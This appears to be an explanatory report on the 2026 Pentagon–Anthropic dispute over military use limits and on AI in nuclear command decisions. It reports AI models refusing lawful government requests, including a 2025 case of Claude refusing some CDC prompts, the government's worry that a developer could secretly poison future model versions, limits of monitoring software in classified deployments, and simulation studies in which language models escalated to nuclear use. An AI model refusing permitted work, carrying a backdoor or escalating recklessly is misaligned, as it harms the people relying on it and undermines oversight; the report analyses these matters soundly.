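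Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to include "any lawful use" terms. On 24 February he met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a supply-chain risk.

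On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that access.

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the American military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such a boycott.

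Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. The war on Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also its negotiator. The memorandum's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one.

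The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" future versions before delivery. This is hard to rule out for any large model, because nobody can fully inspect how one works. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other opaque models, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

Two of Michael's complaints were more practical. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and later explained that its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a ship's crew facing forty incoming drones would have no time to call a supplier. His other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to another software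 vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

### The two laws

Hegseth used two statutes with similar purposes but different definitions, which is one reason the courts could reach different results.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
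| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute beforehand | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
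| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Pentagon's obvious alternative was to let the contract end and buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon had chosen a rarely used statute over ordinary procurement channels.

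### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

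Much of the evidence of motive came from the government's own statements. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin found no sign in the record that officials had considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public, although the same restrictions had applied for two years.

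Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. They had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing how the government could work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She wrote that none of this was "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

The designation also failed for other reasons. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had not given the company a chance to respond before designating it, as the Fifth Amendment required. Nor had it explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael.

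The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled against the government-wide ban and the boycott. This mattered to Anthropic's other business, because the company had estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the ruling did not restore Anthropic's contract or its limits on military use, and Lin said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. A company can therefore win such a case and still have no influence over how the military uses AI.

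### The appeals court's ruling

In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

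Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he gave four main reasons for upholding the designation:

- Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it had refused tasks for government users more than once.
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would work "as needed and intended".
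- The Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term it considered essential, so it was not punishing the company for supporting AI regulation.
- Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He accepted risks on both sides, but wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

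The worry about refusals is reasonable, because a model that has learned to avoid harm may refuse a lawful request that its developers never anticipated, and an officer may discover this at a bad moment. In one known example, from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. This example gives the worry only limited support, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The California court found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious.

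The court's reasoning could also apply to other companies, since most leading models refuse some requests. If a refusal counts as manipulating a product's function, the Pentagon could exclude any supplier whose safety training leads a model to refuse its requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

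Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have ruled for Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about the statutory definition, so she evidently thought the company fell outside it. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

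The different definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because the same events led to both designations. In effect, the courts disagreed about whether Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic if it had refused his terms in private and never criticised them in public. Katsas treated the refusal as sufficient cause, while Lin thought the government had failed to show that it was.

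### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier cases and with the California decision.

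The former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

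The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the ruling stands for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Lawyers cited in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to do this.

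### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract it published lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI calls autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance red lines, but the contract defines both limits largely by reference to existing rules.

The clause on weapons bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may rule out much less than Anthropic wanted. OpenAI has said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive issued later should not weaken it.

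After criticism, OpenAI added a term that the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is closer to Anthropic's position, but the word "intentionally" could still allow a programme that targets foreigners and incidentally collects Americans' messages.

OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It said it would run its models in the cloud rather than hand them over, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. That could give it more control than Anthropic had. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just replaced Anthropic.

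Such safeguards depend on how much a prompt reveals about the output's intended use. If a user asks a model to list every vehicle in a set of images, a filter cannot detect whether the list will go to a traffic planner or to a drone. That would require data on the next step, which in a classified system may happen in other software.

Less is public about the other contracts. According to press reports, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the any-lawful-use standard for classified systems in February, and Google signed a classified agreement on similar terms in April. Google's contract reportedly states that its models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If so, these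 limits are closer to a shared expectation than to a condition Google could enforce. Other suppliers will face the same demand, because Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract.

| | Legal limits | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful | Refusals trained into the model; no access after installation |
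| OpenAI | Any lawful purpose; limits on weapons tied to existing law and policy; no intentional domestic surveillance | Its own cloud service and safety software; cleared staff |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful purpose; statement of unintended uses; no veto | Filters that the government can ask it to adjust |
| xAI, as reported | Any lawful use | Not published |

### Staff at rival companies

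In February, hundreds of employees at Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI took its side. Their open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urged their employers to refuse the same two uses. They feared that the Pentagon would play the companies off against one another, with each giving in because it expected the others to.

In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood how the technology could go wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in the appeals court.

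Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March. She thought the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly signed its agreement anyway.

Employees had less effect than in 2018, when protests led Google to give up Project Maven, probably in part because the work is now far more valuable to the companies. The Pentagon also has more suppliers, so employees at any one company can now do little to deprive it of a capability.

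### Who should set the limits

The government mainly argues, as OpenAI also does, that elected leaders rather than companies should decide how to use force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If each supplier added its own rules, an officer might have to remember which programs are allowed to recommend a strike on a tank and which are only allowed to identify it.

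This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a say in particular operations, but it is weaker against limits that both sides know before they sign, since the government can compare offers and reject any that are too restrictive. The Pentagon could not immediately replace Claude in Maven, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

Anthropic's argument about reliability relies on the supplier knowing its product's limits better than the customer does. A helicopter manufacturer, for example, tests its aircraft and sets a maximum load, and an army that exceeds the limit takes a known risk. This supports a duty to disclose test results more clearly than it supports a ban, because the army might decide in an emergency that the risk was worth taking. But a manufacturer has a stronger reason to refuse when the product is a weapon, because a weapon that selects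 the wrong target may kill civilians who had no part in the decision, while a helicopter crash usually harms the army's own crew.

The argument about surveillance is more political. Anthropic would object even if the system were perfectly reliable, and it has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have. The company can still decline to take part, as a newspaper can decline an advertisement.

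A contract that allows "any lawful use" permits a great deal where the law sets few limits, as with the purchased phone records. The rules can also change after a company has signed. When President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's list of barred uses in June, a contract agreed on those terms in January may have begun to allow more, even though nobody had renegotiated it.

The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had set the limits. Most of the rules in this dispute came from the executive, which also wanted to use the product. The Senate committee's defence bill would have addressed some of the same uses as Anthropic's two prohibitions. Without a statute, the choice has been between the Pentagon's judgement and the company's.

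### What a contract can do in secret

Anthropic has three ways to limit how customers use Claude. It trains the model to refuse some requests, runs software that monitors use and can intervene, and sets terms in a usage policy. In classified systems, only the training works much the same way as it does elsewhere. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. The company also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

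If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Even if it had found out and sued, it might have struggled to prove the breach because the evidence would have been secret. The prohibitions could still have had some effect, because Pentagon lawyers read contracts and many officials obey them without supervision. The department fought hard to remove the clauses, which suggests that it thought they mattered.

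Refusals trained into the model restrain a customer more reliably than promises, because they do not depend on anyone's good faith. However, the D.C. Circuit treated these refusals as a risk to national security. A supplier must therefore either rely on promises it cannot check or build in limits that may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. OpenAI's safety software could raise the same difficulty if it blocked a request during an operation.

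The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that insists on limits. Doing so takes months, which gives the supplier some bargaining power, but only until a competitor's model is ready. The Pentagon would find it harder to avoid the limits if all the leading companies insisted on them, as the signatories of *We Will Not Be Divided* hoped, but OpenAI's agreement made that unlikely.

A contract might achieve more by requiring records than by prohibiting uses that the supplier cannot observe. For example, the Pentagon could agree to log every time a model's output goes directly to a weapon. It would not have to contact the company before firing, but an inspector with security clearance could check the logs each year and report any breaches to Congress and to cleared staff at the company. If the supplier then wanted to withdraw, it could give six months' notice so that no unit lost its software during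 a battle.

Hegseth's January order would not obviously forbid such a clause, because it covers how the Pentagon may use a model, not what records it must keep. But the Pentagon would have to agree to the inspections, and a company that made them a condition of sale could lose the contract to a competitor that did not.

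## Have governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that they will keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. No treaty contains this promise, and most versions of it still allow AI to be used in the steps before a launch, such as detecting an attack, interpreting it and ranking the possible responses.

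### Where AI could enter nuclear forces

AI could enter nuclear command, control and communications systems at five points:

- Early warning. Partly automated systems already detect and track possible missile launches, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. AI could also judge whether a signal is a real attack.
- Intelligence. Software could search satellite images for signs that an enemy is preparing its missiles.
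- Planning. A program could match weapons to targets and rank the options that officers present to a president.
- Communications. AI could reroute orders around damaged links or look for intruders in the network.
- Launch. A system could give the order itself, or carry it out without a person.

A ban on AI making the launch decision covers only the last of these. Suppose warning software mistakes sunlight reflected off clouds for an attack, and reports with 97 per cent confidence that a submarine has fired four missiles, which will land in twelve minutes. Officers spend three minutes checking the report and four more reaching the president, who has five minutes left to decide. By then a planning program has ranked three responses and warned that the first will be impossible once the missiles land. If the president orders a launch, because nobody on the call has realised that the alarm is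 false, the order still complies with the ban, since a human made the decision.

The 97 per cent would be easy to misread because it may measure only how closely the signal resembles a launch, without accounting for how rare attacks are. If a system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year, about 99 in 100 alarms would be false. During a crisis a real attack is more likely, so an alarm deserves more weight, but leaders are also more likely to act on a false one.

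In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly detected American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect the United States to attack with so few missiles. An officer who received only an AI system's conclusion might have less reason to doubt it.

According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, developers have little data with which to train and test AI for nuclear launch decisions, so software that performs well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. If an enemy had corrupted the training data, the operators might not find out until then either. But Agahi writes that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information, which might prevent some false alarms. Governments that hope for this benefit are unlikely to accept a complete ban.

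### What they have promised

| Commitment | Who made it | Main wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political understanding |
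| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA | US Congress | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a statute |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation |

The three Western nuclear powers made their commitment at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the final decision to the information behind it, such as a warning or a list of options given to a president. But the commitment requires human involvement and does not exclude AI. Britain had made this distinction clear two months earlier, when it promised human political control of its weapons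 "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The ICRC's proposed ban on decision-support software in nuclear command would go much further.

The Independent's *AI must not be allowed to control nuclear weapons* reported that an American official urged China and Russia in May 2024 to make a similar promise. China did not agree at first. It did not endorse that September's REAIM Blueprint, which repeated the Western wording, and the White House had earlier disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

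Two months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and reached the understanding recorded in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point. The wording covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision, which may be why China could accept it.

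The American statute has a different gap. Its principle applies to carrying out a president's decision, so it would not stop AI from shaping that decision beforehand. The principle is also a statement of policy, and such statements in American laws generally create no duty a court can enforce. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would set a firmer bar on AI launch decisions.

The Trump administration has maintained the promise but removed a rule that supported it. In May 2026 it told the NPT members that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. A month later it rescinded the Biden administration's AI framework, which included a rule on human involvement in those decisions.

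### The General Assembly vote

Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they apply those policies.

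The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as voting against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The same day, the General Assembly passed its resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6.

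The United States, Britain and France voted against the text, which noted their own promises. They objected that it did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, according to RSIS, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. Pakistan said the text overlooked risks outside command systems, and differences in how countries run those systems and what they disclose about them.

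Some of these objections have merit. If AI can catch false alarms, a government should not have to avoid it. But the resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command, and the states that drafted it mentioned possible benefits for verifying disarmament. It would have added some openness about how humans stay in control, and governments that keep nearly everything about these systems secret had reason to resist that. The General Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

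### Russia, the NPT review and talks with China

Russia has made its own statement rather than joining anyone else's. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, it said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. This wording leaves Russia free to decide how much involvement counts as decisive. Russia had earlier told the UN that human control is an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposes writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

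The review conference could have combined these national statements into a common one, but it ended without agreement on an outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February with no successor.

The Lima understanding has not led to anything more detailed either. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting human control into practice. In September it wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). Outside government, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military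 AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, suggests what the two countries could do.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they would start a nuclear war. They tested five models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each simulation, eight countries run by the same model chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150.

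All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation by the end. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and the other two used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions or less. The version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

Nuclear use was much more common in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which simulated crises between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do without knowing the other side's choice.

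At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor gesture to surrender, and never used any of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model, but it won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline.

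All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those two games and a campaign of limited strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out attacks.

Other rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules counted an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. A model that never conceded may therefore have been playing to win, whereas a real president would have to live with the consequences. Payne acknowledges that his sample was small. The models were also told that one of the leaders they played was unpredictable and tolerant of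 risk.

A larger study, which used questions instead of a game, found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game has many turns, but the difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

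In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But their result also suggests that a different instruction might make a model more aggressive.

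These experiments cannot predict a real war. No government is known to plan to let a language model decide on a launch, and none of the experiments tested how an officer or a president would respond to a model's advice. Their most useful finding for planners may be that the models answer inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of crisis cases. In 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers but not others, so a president who saw only one answer would not know that the next might have been different.

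### Why agreement was easier, and whether anyone can check it

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones because they give up little by doing so. Few leaders want a machine to take their most important decision. An army fighting under radio jamming, however, may gain an immediate advantage from drones that choose their own targets. The United States openly distinguishes between the two, accepting human "control" over nuclear decisions but preferring human "judgement" for conventional weapons (SIPRI, 2026). Agreement on nuclear weapons is also easier because only nine states have them, while many can build an armed drone.

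The promise is also more believable because keeping it is in governments' own interest. A government that let software launch its missiles could be destroyed because of its own programming error. However, Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that an automated nuclear threat may be more credible because humans have less control over it. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might therefore see some value in automatic retaliation.

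Nobody outside a government can verify the promise. Inspectors can count missile silos, but without access to the government's software they cannot tell whether AI ranks the warnings that reach a president. As with targeting software, giving them access might reveal how to deceive the system. Even with full access, they would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered the software's advice or simply approved it.

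Governments could still make the promise more specific. The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on their precautions, with independent audits. Its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. For example, nuclear powers could agree that no alarm should reach a president until two different kinds of sensor have detected the attack, and that one of the two should work without AI. They could discuss such a rule without revealing their software.

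Perry World House thinks that agreements covering AI and nuclear weapons together may be more likely to succeed than agreements on either subject alone. This is plausible for launch decisions, because every government has a reason to comply. It is less certain for early warning and planning, because a government that gave up faster software could not tell whether its rivals had done the same.
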